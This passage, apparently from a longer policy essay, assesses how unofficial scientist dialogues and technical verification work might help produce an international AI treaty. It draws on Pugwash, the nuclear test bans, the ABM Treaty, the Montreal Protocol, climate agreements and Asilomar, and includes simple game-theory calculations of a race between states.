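Being close to power has both advantages and drawbacks for participants in unofficial talks. *Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar 2023), a review of the evidence for USIP, discusses a dilemma that the scholar Herman Kraft identified: people close to officials have better information and more influence, but they find it harder to think critically about their government's position. A retired minister, for example, may be able to get an idea heard within a day but be unwilling to suggest it.

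Fisher and colleagues cite David Capie's work on Southeast Asia, which argues that officials are most likely to take up outside ideas when circumstances are changing and they need something new. They also cite Cuhadar's comparison of four Israeli-Palestinian dialogues, in which ideas that reached only one side's decision makers were much less likely to succeed, however well connected the participants were.

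RAND's *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), Dalia Dassa Kaye's study of unofficial security dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia, describes some plausible successes. For example, Indian and Pakistani participants discussed giving notice of ballistic missile tests, and their governments later agreed to do so. The discussions may have influenced the agreement, but officials might have had the same idea independently. A dated briefing and an official paper that used a participant's wording would be stronger evidence. Practitioners have many beliefs about when ideas reach officials, but these "have yet to be validated", according to *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, a study of Israeli-Palestinian dialogues.

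### Reassurance about intentions

A state that arms out of fear will frighten its rival into arming as well. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and it can produce an arms race that neither side wanted. Founders Pledge gives the example of the Soviet biological weapons programme. The United States renounced such weapons and signed the convention that banned them, but some Soviet officials apparently took continuing defensive research at an American army laboratory as evidence of a secret weapons programme, and they expanded their own. Much of this account comes from Ken Alibek, a defector who had helped run the Soviet programme and had some reason to portray it as a response to a threat.

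Experts who met regularly might have corrected such a mistake, but it isn't obvious how, since a hostile state would also claim to be peaceful. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that a state can reassure others by doing something that a hostile state would consider too harmful to its interests, such as opening a sensitive site to inspectors. Participants in a dialogue can help identify such an action by asking one another what evidence their governments would believe.

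Observers can also learn from things that nobody intended to reveal, such as who attends, who defers to whom, and whether a delegation treats its own safety scientists with respect. Founders Pledge suggests that analysts compare these impressions with independent evidence, such as data on AI chip supplies.

Reassurance helps only if the fear was exaggerated. If a rival intends to win at any cost, a good dialogue should make the other side more suspicious. It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether dialogue has succeeded, because governments' assessments of their rivals are mostly secret. Outsiders might notice only that a government had relaxed a policy it used to justify by pointing to its rival.

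### A way to check

When governments want the same agreement but cannot see how to check that the other side is keeping it, scientists can contribute technical ideas that further talks between diplomats would not produce. In the Cold War negotiations on nuclear testing, scientists proposed automatic seismic detectors after the Soviet Union objected to foreign inspectors. Governments did not end up using the detectors, but Founders Pledge credits the proposal with helping to move the deadlocked talks forward.

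Scientists can help bring about an agreement by demonstrating a way to verify it, but only if verification is the real obstacle. Governments often complain about inspections when they dislike the agreement itself, and a new verification method won't satisfy them for long. If an official drops an objection soon after scientists demonstrate a method, the objection was probably sincere. The clearest evidence that the dialogue contributed would be a treaty annex or agency procedure that adopted the method.

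### An illustration: two states and a race

In this hypothetical example, two states each decide whether to race to develop a dangerous AI capability or hold back. The numbers show how much each outcome is worth to the state making the choice.

| | The other state restrains | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state restrains | 4 | 0 |
| This state races | 3 | 2 |

Both states do best if both show restraint. But a state that shows restraint alone gets nothing, so it needs some confidence that its rival will do the same. Let p be the probability it assigns to its rival showing restraint. Restraint is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is at least as good as racing if 4p is at least p + 2, so p must be at least 2/3.

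A state that sees a one-half chance that its rival will hold back will race, even though it would prefer both to hold back. If its rival reasons the same way, each gets a payoff of 2 instead of 4. A dialogue that raised both states' estimates to 0.7 would be enough for both to hold back, without inspectors or penalties.

If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner would gain a lasting military advantage, the expected value of racing is 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2. Restraint would be the better choice only if p were at least 2, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. Even a state that is certain of its rival's restraint does better by racing, so trust alone cannot make restraint the better choice.

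Enforcement can make up the difference. Let q be the chance that others detect a state that races, and F the penalty they then impose. Enforcement lowers the average value of racing by qF, so restraint is at least as good as racing if qF is at least 2 − p. For a state with p at 0.9, qF must be at least 1.1. F must therefore be at least 2.2 if inspectors catch half of all violations, and at least 4.4 if they catch a quarter.

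Better detection therefore lets governments agree on milder penalties, which they are more likely to carry out. Trust still helps, because with the same 50% chance of detection, a state that puts p at only 0.5 needs a penalty of 3 before it will hold back. If qF reaches 2, a state loses nothing by holding back, even if it is sure that its rival will race. One possible penalty is loss of market access, which the Beijing signatories proposed and the Venice statement, in the version Gardels printed, also suggests.

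In these terms, reassurance raises p, verification raises q, and a binding agreement fixes F and commits other states to impose it. A shared diagnosis can change the payoffs. If scientists persuaded both governments that the winner of a race might lose control of its own systems, the value of racing alone could fall from 5 back to 3, and trust would again be enough. Any value below 4 would have this effect, although a state would need more trust as the value approached 4. Warnings about loss of control may therefore help an agreement more than warnings about a rival's weapons, which give a state a reason to race.

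The example leaves out a great deal. If there were ten states, and each thought every other state was 90% likely to restrain itself, the chance that all nine others would do so would be only about 39%, assuming those chances were independent. Companies do most of the work in AI, so a government that sincerely promised restraint might still fail to deliver it, and p has to cover the other state's control over its laboratories as well as its intentions. Leaders also have domestic rivals, and a successor may not keep the promise. No one knows whether racing alone is worth 3 or 5, and the two governments may disagree.

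The formula also assumes that someone punishes a state for racing even when both states are racing. If a state would impose the penalty only when it had held back, the minimum F at 50% detection would rise from 2.2 to about 2.4 for the trusting state and from 3 to 6 for the doubtful one. Penalties that depend on the other state's good behaviour are therefore a poor substitute for trusting it. However, real states make this choice repeatedly, and the fear of losing future cooperation can restrain them without a formal penalty.

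### What researchers have measured

Most of the evidence concerns how dialogue affects its participants. Fisher and colleagues reviewed dialogues between identity groups in long-running conflicts and found that most improved participants' views of the other side, and that empathy and trust usually increased. Some of these gains disappeared after participants went home, especially where the conflict continued. Few researchers have used randomised experiments. AI scientists also differ from the groups in the review because they share a profession and many had no hostility to overcome.

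A 2006 meta-analysis cited by Founders Pledge found an average correlation of −0.215 between contact with another group and prejudice against it. That is a small effect, equivalent to less than 5% of the variation in prejudice. Founders Pledge declines to rely on this research, partly because disputes between states often have causes other than prejudice.

How a conversation is conducted may matter as much as whether it takes place. *The power of being heard* describes experiments in which Palestinians thought better of Israelis after describing their own situation to an Israeli. Writing about it for no reader had no effect. Israelis' attitudes improved more when they took in the Palestinian's perspective. If this applies to diplomacy at all, organisers should be wary of meetings in which scientists from the stronger country do most of the explaining.

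Effects on policy are much harder to measure. Kaye estimated that about 750 people, including some 200 from the military, took part in unofficial Middle Eastern security dialogues during the 1990s. They acquired a common vocabulary, and their ideas influenced parts of the peace treaty between Israel and Jordan. But such dialogues rarely led to dramatic policy changes, and in the Middle East the new ideas mostly did not spread beyond the people who attended. Participants in South Asia had more success, partly because the public was more ready for reconciliation. Kaye could not observe how either region would have developed without the meetings.

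*The effectiveness of tracks of diplomacy strategies in third-party interventions* (Bohmelt, 2010) was the first large statistical test of official and unofficial mediation in conflicts. It found that official mediation tended to work best, though official and unofficial efforts together could do better than either alone. Bohmelt tried to correct for mediators not choosing conflicts at random. Founders Pledge reports that combined efforts were 1.2 times as effective as official ones alone, but warns against putting much weight on the figure. Governments may well allow unofficial talks mainly in disputes they already expect to settle. The mediators in the study were also intervening in other people's conflicts, whereas scientists in AI safety dialogues are discussing a technology that their own countries are building.

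Other researchers have found the same gap. USIP commissioned a review of its own dialogue projects in 2015 because few people had compared the projects' effects beyond the participants. *Tracking for peace*, by de Vries and Maoz, examined the obstacles to political influence through the experiences of Israeli-Jewish participants, so its evidence comes from only one side of the dialogue. None of these studies measures how much dialogue between scientists changes the chance of a treaty.

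### How dialogue can fail or do harm

The most common failure is probably that officials ignore the dialogue. According to Jones's *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, many American diplomats considered unofficial talks irrelevant at best, and some thought them a nuisance. Kaye found similar suspicion among officials in South Asia, where participants could pass on their ideas only through informal contacts.

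The outcome can be worse if only one government listens. In the first version of the illustration, a dialogue that raised trust in only one government could lead that state to restrain itself alone and get nothing in return. Organisers therefore need ways to reach officials on both sides. USIP advises both officials and private participants to report back to government. Founders Pledge also recommends inviting more right-leaning participants, since some dialogues lean slightly liberal and a treaty needs support in the US Senate. If a dialogue continues through an unsympathetic administration, its participants can at least have proposals ready for the next one.

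False reassurance is more dangerous than indifference. Suppose, in the first version, that a rival's real chance of showing restraint is 0.5, but friendly meetings have raised a state's estimate to 0.8. The state will show restraint and get 2 on average, but it would have averaged 2.5 by racing. This error is easy to make because, as Kaye notes, the people who attend dialogues are usually moderate and pragmatic. They may describe their own views honestly and still give a misleading picture of their government. A civilian scientist may also know nothing about a military programme.

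Dialogue doesn't always build trust. Some of the participants Kaye studied came away with a worse opinion of their adversary. The organisers of a year of unofficial talks between Americans and Pakistanis wrote in War on the Rocks that the differences between the two countries were "deep and daunting". Founders Pledge regards such discoveries as useful, and suggests debriefing participants after each meeting to catch attempts at deception. Debriefing is a sensible precaution, but it works best for governments whose intelligence services can check what participants report.

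Foreign sponsorship can also discredit an idea. Kaye found widespread suspicion in South Asia that confidence-building measures, such as advance notice of military exercises, were a foreign import. Founders Pledge warns that governments may see a dialogue as an attempt to manipulate them, and would prefer money from neutral countries. People who organise AI dialogues have known of these dangers from the start. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) discussed the possible harms and benefits of these events, and Heide co-founded the organisation that now runs IDAIS.

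Dialogue may also take the place of negotiation. A government that doesn't want a treaty can send experts to meetings for years and tell its critics that it is engaging with the problem, while developers continue to train more capable models. Founders Pledge estimates that a session usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000, which is little for a government, and a philanthropist may pay. Scientists may unintentionally help a government delay, because they can produce another statement but not a treaty.

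Researchers on Track II diplomacy reply that unofficial talks and negotiations serve different purposes. According to Fisher and colleagues, unofficial talks can help governments explore ideas before committing to negotiations, revive stalled official talks, and solve problems in carrying out an agreement. A commentary in China-US Focus similarly argues that unofficial exchanges on AI can help deepen official US-China talks. Bohmelt's results also fit this view, although an average over many conflicts cannot rule out that unofficial talks replaced negotiations in some of them.

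A dialogue can delay a treaty only if governments would have negotiated without it. The risk of delay is greater with official dialogues and summits than with private meetings, because few voters would accept a gathering of scientists in Venice as proof that their government was acting, while a ministerial dialogue with a date for its next session would be more convincing. A government that means to go further will at some point appoint negotiators, give them a mandate and set a date for a draft text. If it cites the dialogue as a reason to put off these steps, critics are right to say that the dialogue is delaying a treaty.

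## What did scientists contribute to earlier treaties?

People who want a treaty on AI often point to earlier successes on nuclear weapons and the ozone layer, but historians still disagree about how much scientists contributed to them. Successful treaties also attract more attention than failed campaigns, so a list of successes exaggerates what scientists can achieve. The climate treaties and the 1975 Asilomar conference are useful comparisons because scientists largely agreed in both cases, yet governments accepted only weak obligations on climate and adopted no treaty after Asilomar.

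### Nuclear weapons, 1955 to 1972

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, Castle Bravo, was far more powerful than its designers expected. Radioactive fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat outside the exclusion zone, and one of the crew died. Newspapers around the world covered the accident. On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, which Albert Einstein and nine others had also signed. The manifesto asked scientists to "assemble in conference" and assess the danger from weapons of mass destruction. Only one of the eleven signatories, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, lived in a communist country.

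The conference brought 22 scientists from ten countries to the Canadian village of Pugwash in July 1957, and the series that followed kept the name. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes a method much like that of IDAIS. A small committee chose whom to invite, and participants came as individuals, talked in private and published a statement afterwards. But Pugwash was more of a standing organisation. By 1962 it had ten national groups, which followed nuclear developments between meetings and reported to the central committee. Pugwash also broke with its first donor, the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton, because Americans had come to see his anti-war activities as pro-Soviet.

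Gardels likens IDAIS to Pugwash, which he considers influential in achieving the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, drew up a similar list in 1972 of six agreements that he thought had resulted from Pugwash proposals. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) reproduces his list. But Millionshchikov was writing to justify continued government support for his group, as *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) points out, so he had good reason to be generous in crediting Pugwash.

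In the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but remained free to test underground. Scientists had spent years telling the public about fallout, often contradicting official assurances. In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling began an appeal for a complete ban on testing. About 2,000 American scientists signed within two weeks, and the total later reached 11,000 worldwide, according to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*. The article gives scientists part of the credit for the treaty, but it wrongly lists Einstein, who died in 1955, among those who signed the appeal.

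Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* gives more weight to public protest, and calls the "Ban the Bomb" marches a major impetus for the treaty. This is only partly an alternative explanation, since the marchers had learned about fallout from scientists. State interests are a stronger alternative. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders, and both countries had just finished large series of atmospheric tests. They could go on developing weapons through underground tests, and the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after 1963. France had first tested a nuclear weapon only in 1960, and China had not yet tested one. Both wanted to be free to test in the atmosphere, and neither signed. France carried out its last atmospheric test in 1974 and China in 1980.

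Scientists deserve much of the credit for making fallout a political problem. They wanted to end all nuclear testing, but the governments gave up only the kind they could most easily do without.

### How an American idea reached Moscow

The case that scientists influenced a treaty is stronger for the ABM Treaty of 1972. An anti-ballistic missile shoots down an incoming nuclear missile. A group of American scientists and strategists had concluded that such defences would make war more likely, though many Soviet scientists and officials thought they were harmless.

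As a simplified example, suppose a state wants 100 of its missiles to reach their targets even after an enemy's first strike has destroyed 80% of its arsenal. It needs 500 missiles. If the enemy then builds 100 interceptors, each able to stop one missile, the state needs 1,000, because 200 would survive the strike and 100 of those would get through. A fairly small defence therefore doubles the arsenal the state needs. A crisis is also more dangerous until the state builds the extra missiles. If the enemy fires first, the state is left with 100 missiles, and the interceptors can stop them all, so the state has a reason to fire before it loses the rest.

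In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) traces this reasoning to a national epistemic community in the United States. In his account, the American government chose the experts' theory as its basis for negotiation, the theory spread to the Soviet Union, and the treaty embodied it. The experts disagreed about a good deal but agreed on enough to oppose their rivals. Individuals also carried some of the ideas into government. Schelling and Henry Kissinger both attended an arms control seminar that Harvard and MIT ran around 1960, and Kissinger later oversaw the American side of the negotiations as President Nixon's national security adviser.

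The Soviet participants in Pugwash did not accept the argument at first, and the Americans worked hard to persuade them. Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces* (1999) follows Millionshchikov, who seems to have been sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic by the end of that year, after several informal meetings. The evidence comes mainly from two Americans who met him before and after this apparent change. Full conferences were too large for this kind of persuasion. Kubbig's *Communicators in the Cold War* (1996) stresses the role of a smaller US-Soviet study group, first proposed at a Pugwash meeting in Moscow in 1960. The Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led its American side from 1962 until it ended in 1975.

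Kubbig believes that Pugwash and the Doty group radically changed the Soviet leadership's position. He thinks they succeeded because they raised the subject at the right moment, built lasting networks, and looked for interests that both sides shared. He also says the debates were not purely scientific, since participants used calculations to argue about whether missile defence was desirable and how the two countries should live with each other.

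If Soviet scientists did persuade their government to limit missile defences, it took years. In June 1967 the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, was still arguing for missile defence to President Johnson. At a Pugwash conference that year, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits and a Soviet military official argued against them, and political leaders in Moscow learned of the dispute. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each side two defended sites, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

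Other explanations for the ABM Treaty do not depend on scientists. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements serve several purposes at once, and that supporters of the ABM Treaty advanced disarmament, stability and national advantage. An official who did not care about the theory of stability could still have wanted the treaty because it constrained the other side. Evangelista himself lists further causes, including rough parity between the two arsenals, the cost of the arms race to the Soviet economy, and fear of war. Soviet leaders may also have decided that their interceptors would never work well, in which case they gave up little. They could have heard the case against missile defence from American officials, who made it to Kosygin directly in 1967.

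### Delegates under supervision

Historians who doubt the influence of Pugwash also point to official control of the participants. The Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party supervised the Soviet delegation, which often argued for what the party had told it to support. Lüscher's *Party, Peers, Publicity*, a study of the Soviet group between 1955 and 1960, describes its members' overlapping loyalties to the government and to fellow scientists. China controlled its delegation too. Western participants were also less independent than the founders had hoped. Evangelista and colleagues report that some Americans stayed in close touch with the White House to be more credible to foreigners, and that in the early 1960s the State Department forbade members of a government advisory board to meet Soviet scientists separately under Pugwash's name.

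Supervision makes a delegate's agreement less convincing, since he may be following instructions, but it can also make the meeting a more useful channel to his government. Soviet leaders wanted to know what their scientists were doing, and they also learned from reports on the delegation what the Americans were arguing. Physics Today's review of Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces* describes institutions in both countries that instinctively dismissed the scientists as "amateurs". Soviet scientists nevertheless had better access to their leaders than American scientists had to theirs, according to Evangelista, because the Soviet leadership respected them and they had fewer competitors for its attention.

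Kraft and colleagues conclude that Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and may also have influenced policy directly. Many of the records that could settle the question are still secret. On the available evidence, Pugwash and its offshoots probably helped Soviet leaders accept the argument against missile defence sooner. Nobody has shown that there would have been no treaty without them.

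The comparison between Pugwash and AI dialogue has limits. Evangelista notes that unofficial contacts between Americans and Soviets were rare, which made Pugwash special, whereas Americans and Chinese have many other ways to meet. He also doesn't know whether Chinese scientists have the same privileged access to their leaders. Pugwash was also less united than its statements suggest. In the 1960s the American and Soviet delegates took nuclear deterrence as their starting point, while their Japanese colleagues wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, so an agreement between the scientists of two great powers can leave out what other countries most want.

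### Test monitoring: what the instruments could detect

Scientists had a more direct effect on the nuclear test bans by working out which tests a country could detect from outside another's borders. Explosions in the atmosphere scatter radioactive debris, which aircraft can collect far away. An underground explosion may release none, but it sends out seismic waves. Earthquakes do too, so observers also have to identify what they have detected. Seismologists look at how deep the event was and at the mix of waves it produced. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slip past each other, which usually produces stronger waves along the surface.

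From 1 July to 21 August 1958, experts from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva to decide whether anyone could verify a ban on nuclear tests. Their governments had chosen them, so this Conference of Experts was an official meeting, unlike Pugwash. They designed a worldwide network of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships. They thought it could probably detect explosions of one to five kilotons (a kiloton equals a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons). Even at five kilotons and above, they expected 20 to 100 earthquakes a year to look like possible explosions, so inspectors would have to visit some of the sites.

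The political conditions for a treaty were good. According to Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, Khrushchev announced a halt to Soviet tests in 1958, Eisenhower joined it five months later, and treaty talks began that October. But the experts had relied heavily on a single American underground test, and new tests that autumn produced weaker signals than they had assumed. American officials calculated that the Geneva network would perform only as well at 20 kilotons as the experts had promised it would at five. Researchers at RAND also showed that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. When experts from both sides met again at the end of 1959, they couldn't agree on the data.

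Some arithmetic shows how serious this was. For explosions in hard, stable rock, such as that of the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, seismologists later used roughly this formula, where *m* is the seismic magnitude and *Y* the yield in kilotons:

*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

A one-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of about 4.45. In a 1966 experiment, American scientists found that muffling an explosion in a salt cavity reduced its signal about seventyfold. A muffled one-kiloton explosion would therefore produce the same signal as an unmuffled explosion of 1/70 of a kiloton, with a magnitude of about 3.1. Earthquakes are roughly ten times as common at each magnitude as at the next one up, so a network that had to detect the muffled explosion would have to sort through more than 20 times as many earthquakes as one that only had to detect the unmuffled explosion.

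Governments responded by proposing to ban only the tests they could identify. In February 1960 Eisenhower offered a treaty that would prohibit underground tests above magnitude 4.75 and permit smaller ones. When the two sides returned to a complete ban, they disagreed about inspections. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven a year and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The automatic detectors that scientists proposed in these years, partly through Pugwash, narrowed the disagreement but didn't end it. That summer the negotiators dropped underground tests from the treaty and banned all others, which could be monitored without on-site inspections.

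The limits of the instruments only partly explain the failure to agree on a complete ban. Some American weapons scientists wanted to keep testing and used each new doubt about detection to argue against a ban, and the Soviet government disliked having any foreign inspector on its territory. Three visits and seven were close enough that two governments that badly wanted a complete ban could probably have settled on five.

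### Two decades of preparation

The two governments negotiated over underground tests again in 1974 and signed a treaty that limited them to 150 kilotons. To check compliance, an observer now had to measure the size of an explosion as well as detect it. By the formula above, a legal test of 150 kilotons in Kazakhstan has a magnitude of about 6.1. A common formula for the softer and hotter rock under the American test site in Nevada is *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y*, by which the same magnitude would mean more than 450 kilotons. American officials who made too little allowance for the difference in geology accused the Soviet Union of cheating. The two countries ratified the treaty only in 1990, after agreeing on better measurements.

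Scientists acting unofficially helped with this problem. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up American seismic instruments near the Kazakh test site. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov, a close adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, championed the project on the Soviet side. According to Physics Today, Gorbachev had halted Soviet tests from August 1985 through 1986, so his government also had a political reason to show that it would accept monitoring. Evangelista counts the acceptance of intrusive inspections among the successes or partial successes of the scientists' movement.

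The Group of Scientific Experts was less famous but did more for the final treaty. Governments at the disarmament conference in Geneva created it in 1976, following a Swedish proposal, to work out how countries could share seismic data. Governments nominated its members, who had no authority to negotiate a ban. They ran worldwide trials in 1984 and 1991 and began a third in 1995. For most of that time there was no prospect of a comprehensive treaty, and their work produced little except reports and better equipment.

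When governments began to negotiate the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in 1994, they had a working model to copy. The 1996 treaty provides for 16 laboratories and 321 monitoring stations, of which 170 measure seismic waves, 80 detect radioactive particles or gases, 60 record low-frequency sound in the air, and 11 record sound under water. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, however small. Its negotiators accepted that the network might miss the smallest tests, but judged that a country couldn't learn much from them without a serious risk of discovery. The network has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, including the first, in 2006, which was probably below one kiloton.

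The negotiations took place because the Cold War had ended. France and China had also completed their last series of tests by the summer of 1996, and the established nuclear powers could rely on past data and computer models. But the talks took less than three years, and without the Group of Scientific Experts, the negotiators would have had to design a monitoring system during them. The talks could then easily have outlasted the favourable politics. The Group's work is the clearest technical contribution by scientists in any of the four cases.

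The monitoring network did not bring the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) into force. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. American opponents doubted that the network would detect very small tests, but they also worried about whether untested weapons would stay reliable, which monitoring could not address. The stations already operate and share data, but countries cannot demand an inspection on another country's territory until the treaty takes effect.

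### Ozone: a hypothesis becomes a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators, were damaging the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that they drift up into the stratosphere intact. There, strong sunlight breaks off a chlorine atom, which reacts with ozone and emerges unchanged:

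Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Because the second reaction releases the chlorine again, a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland had the chemistry and a forecast, but no measurements of damage. Even so, the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Estimates of eventual ozone loss then went up and down. The US National Research Council put it at about 16% in 1979 but at 2% to 4% in 1984, and political interest faded.

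In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling by a large fraction every spring. No model had predicted this. On 16 September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs from 1986 levels by the end of the 1990s. Scientists had not yet published the aircraft measurements, taken that same month, that established chlorine as the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole.

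Haas sees the protocol as a success for an epistemic community. In another article in the 1992 special issue that introduced the idea, he described a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials, particularly at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the UN Environment Programme. They shared a view of the causes, held posts close to the negotiations and pressed for strict controls. His account explains well why the American government, despite its sceptics, argued for much deeper cuts than the Europeans wanted.

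The political scientist Karen Litfin studied the same events in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) and reached a different conclusion. She argues that the science was compatible with several policies, and that the choice among them depended on who framed it. Many of those who framed it were officials she calls knowledge brokers, who translated research for negotiators. For example, EPA analysts shifted attention from the disputed forecasts of ozone loss to a simpler quantity, the amount of chlorine in the atmosphere. They could then show that emissions of a major CFC would have to fall by about 85% just to stop its concentration from rising. Negotiators formally left the Antarctic ozone hole out of their calculations because nobody could yet explain it, but Litfin thinks it made them much more willing to act as a precaution.

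Litfin's account fits the dates better, because the agreement came before the proof. But Haas is right that framing the problem required scientific knowledge. An official who had never worked with atmospheric chemists would not have thought to count chlorine.

Others credit industry. A few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont, the largest, made about a quarter. DuPont supported international limits from 1986, and some historians suspect that it expected to profit from substitutes its competitors lacked. American producers also faced likely regulation at home and preferred a rule that also bound their foreign rivals. But DuPont had largely stopped its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it when regulation became likely again. It did not announce that it would stop making CFCs until March 1988, after a large scientific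 review had found ozone losses over the northern hemisphere too. The prospect of a treaty gave companies a reason to develop the substitutes that made it affordable.

The costs were also small compared with the harm. The EPA estimated that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion over many decades and bring benefits worth trillions, mostly by preventing skin cancer deaths. On those figures the country would have gained even if it had acted alone. In the illustration of two states in a race, a government with so much to gain from restraint hardly needs to trust the other.

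### How the ozone limits could follow the science

The 1987 cuts were too small to protect the ozone layer, and many of the scientists involved knew it. The protocol's best feature was a way to correct this without starting again. It works in four steps:

1. At least every four years, panels of experts assess the science, the environmental effects, the available technology and the costs.
2. Using these assessments, the parties may adjust the limits and deadlines for any substance that the protocol already controls.
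3. They try to agree by consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided that it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. (The 1987 text instead required the majority to account for at least half of the parties' consumption.)
4. The adjustment normally binds every party six months after it receives formal notice, including any that voted against. No legislature has to ratify it.

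The parties soon used the procedure. In 1990 they decided that developed countries should stop using CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Developing countries had more time, and from 1990 a special fund helped them with the cost. In practice the parties have adjusted limits by consensus, but a government that knows it could lose a vote has less reason to hold out.

Adding a new substance requires a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. This protects governments from unwanted obligations on entirely new industries, but it slows the response when a manufacturer replaces one harmful chemical with another. Under the same rules, parties to an AI treaty could lower a limit on computation by adjustment, but covering a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to list might take years of ratification.

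The protocol also restricts trade in CFCs with countries outside it, which helped to persuade nearly every state to join. The ozone layer is slowly recovering, and most of it should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040, according to a UN-backed assessment in 2022. Scientists deserve more credit here than in any other case, because nobody would have noticed the problem without them. But they were also lucky that the chemical industry could replace CFCs fairly easily. If CFCs had been as hard to replace as petrol, the same scientific agreement might have led to a treaty more like those on climate.

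### Climate: agreement without strong obligations

In 1979 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5°C. That range held up well for four decades. In 1985 scientists meeting in Villach, Austria, advised governments to consider a global convention. In 1988 a conference of scientists, officials and others in Toronto proposed a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005, but emissions rose by about a third over that period.

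In the UN climate convention of 1992, developed countries agreed only to try to return their emissions to 1990 levels by the end of the decade. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets to cut developed countries' emissions by about 5% on average, but China and India had no targets and the United States never ratified it. Canada ratified it, missed its target by a wide margin and withdrew. The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires each country to submit a plan and report on its progress, but each country chooses its own target and has no legal duty to reach it.

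Scientific agreement on climate change was at least as strong as it had been on ozone. By the time of the Paris conference, several studies had found that well over 90% of climate researchers, or of papers that took a position, attributed recent warming to human activity. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also had a much more elaborate procedure for getting governments to accept the findings than the ozone experts ever had.

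Companies with an interest in fossil fuels paid for campaigns to make the science look uncertain. These campaigns mattered, especially in American politics, but they can't fully explain the weak treaties, because governments that completely accepted the science also avoided strict obligations. Fossil fuels supplied around four-fifths of the world's energy throughout this period, through millions of power stations, vehicles and boilers. CFCs, by contrast, came from a handful of factories, and few voters noticed when their refrigerators changed. A country that cuts its emissions also pays the full cost but shares the benefit with everyone else, and much of that benefit goes to people not yet born.

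Climate scientists have still influenced what the treaties contain. The Paris Agreement's goals of 2°C and 1.5°C make sense only because researchers could say what would happen at different temperatures. Countries also calculate their emissions by methods the climate panel wrote. So governments accepted the scientists' measurements and long-term aims, but refused the obligations that would have achieved those aims. Those obligations had to wait for cheaper solar panels, wind turbines and batteries, which now provide much of the emissions cuts that treaty drafters once hoped targets would bring. Greater scientific certainty early on would probably have changed less than an earlier fall in the price of clean energy.

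### Asilomar: rules without a treaty

Scientists sometimes manage a risk without asking governments for a treaty. In 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists and several from the Soviet Union, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with safety precautions matched to the risk of each experiment, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait.

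The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976, and several other countries did something similar. The guidelines worked because the scientists at Asilomar did much of the research themselves and depended on public grants, which an agency could withdraw. Later experience suggested that most of the experiments were safer than the scientists had feared, so the rules soon became looser.

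The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA kept biological weapons off the agenda. That helped the participants agree, but it also meant that their rules did nothing about the worst use of the technology, which the Soviet government was then pursuing in secret. Companies do most advanced AI work with their own money, which was not true of biology in 1975, so threatening to withhold grants would give a research agency little influence over them.

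### Which of these conditions does AI share?

In the table, "substitute" means anything that let the parties give up the prohibited activity at an acceptable cost.

| Case | Measurable object | Few producers | Substitute | Visible harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
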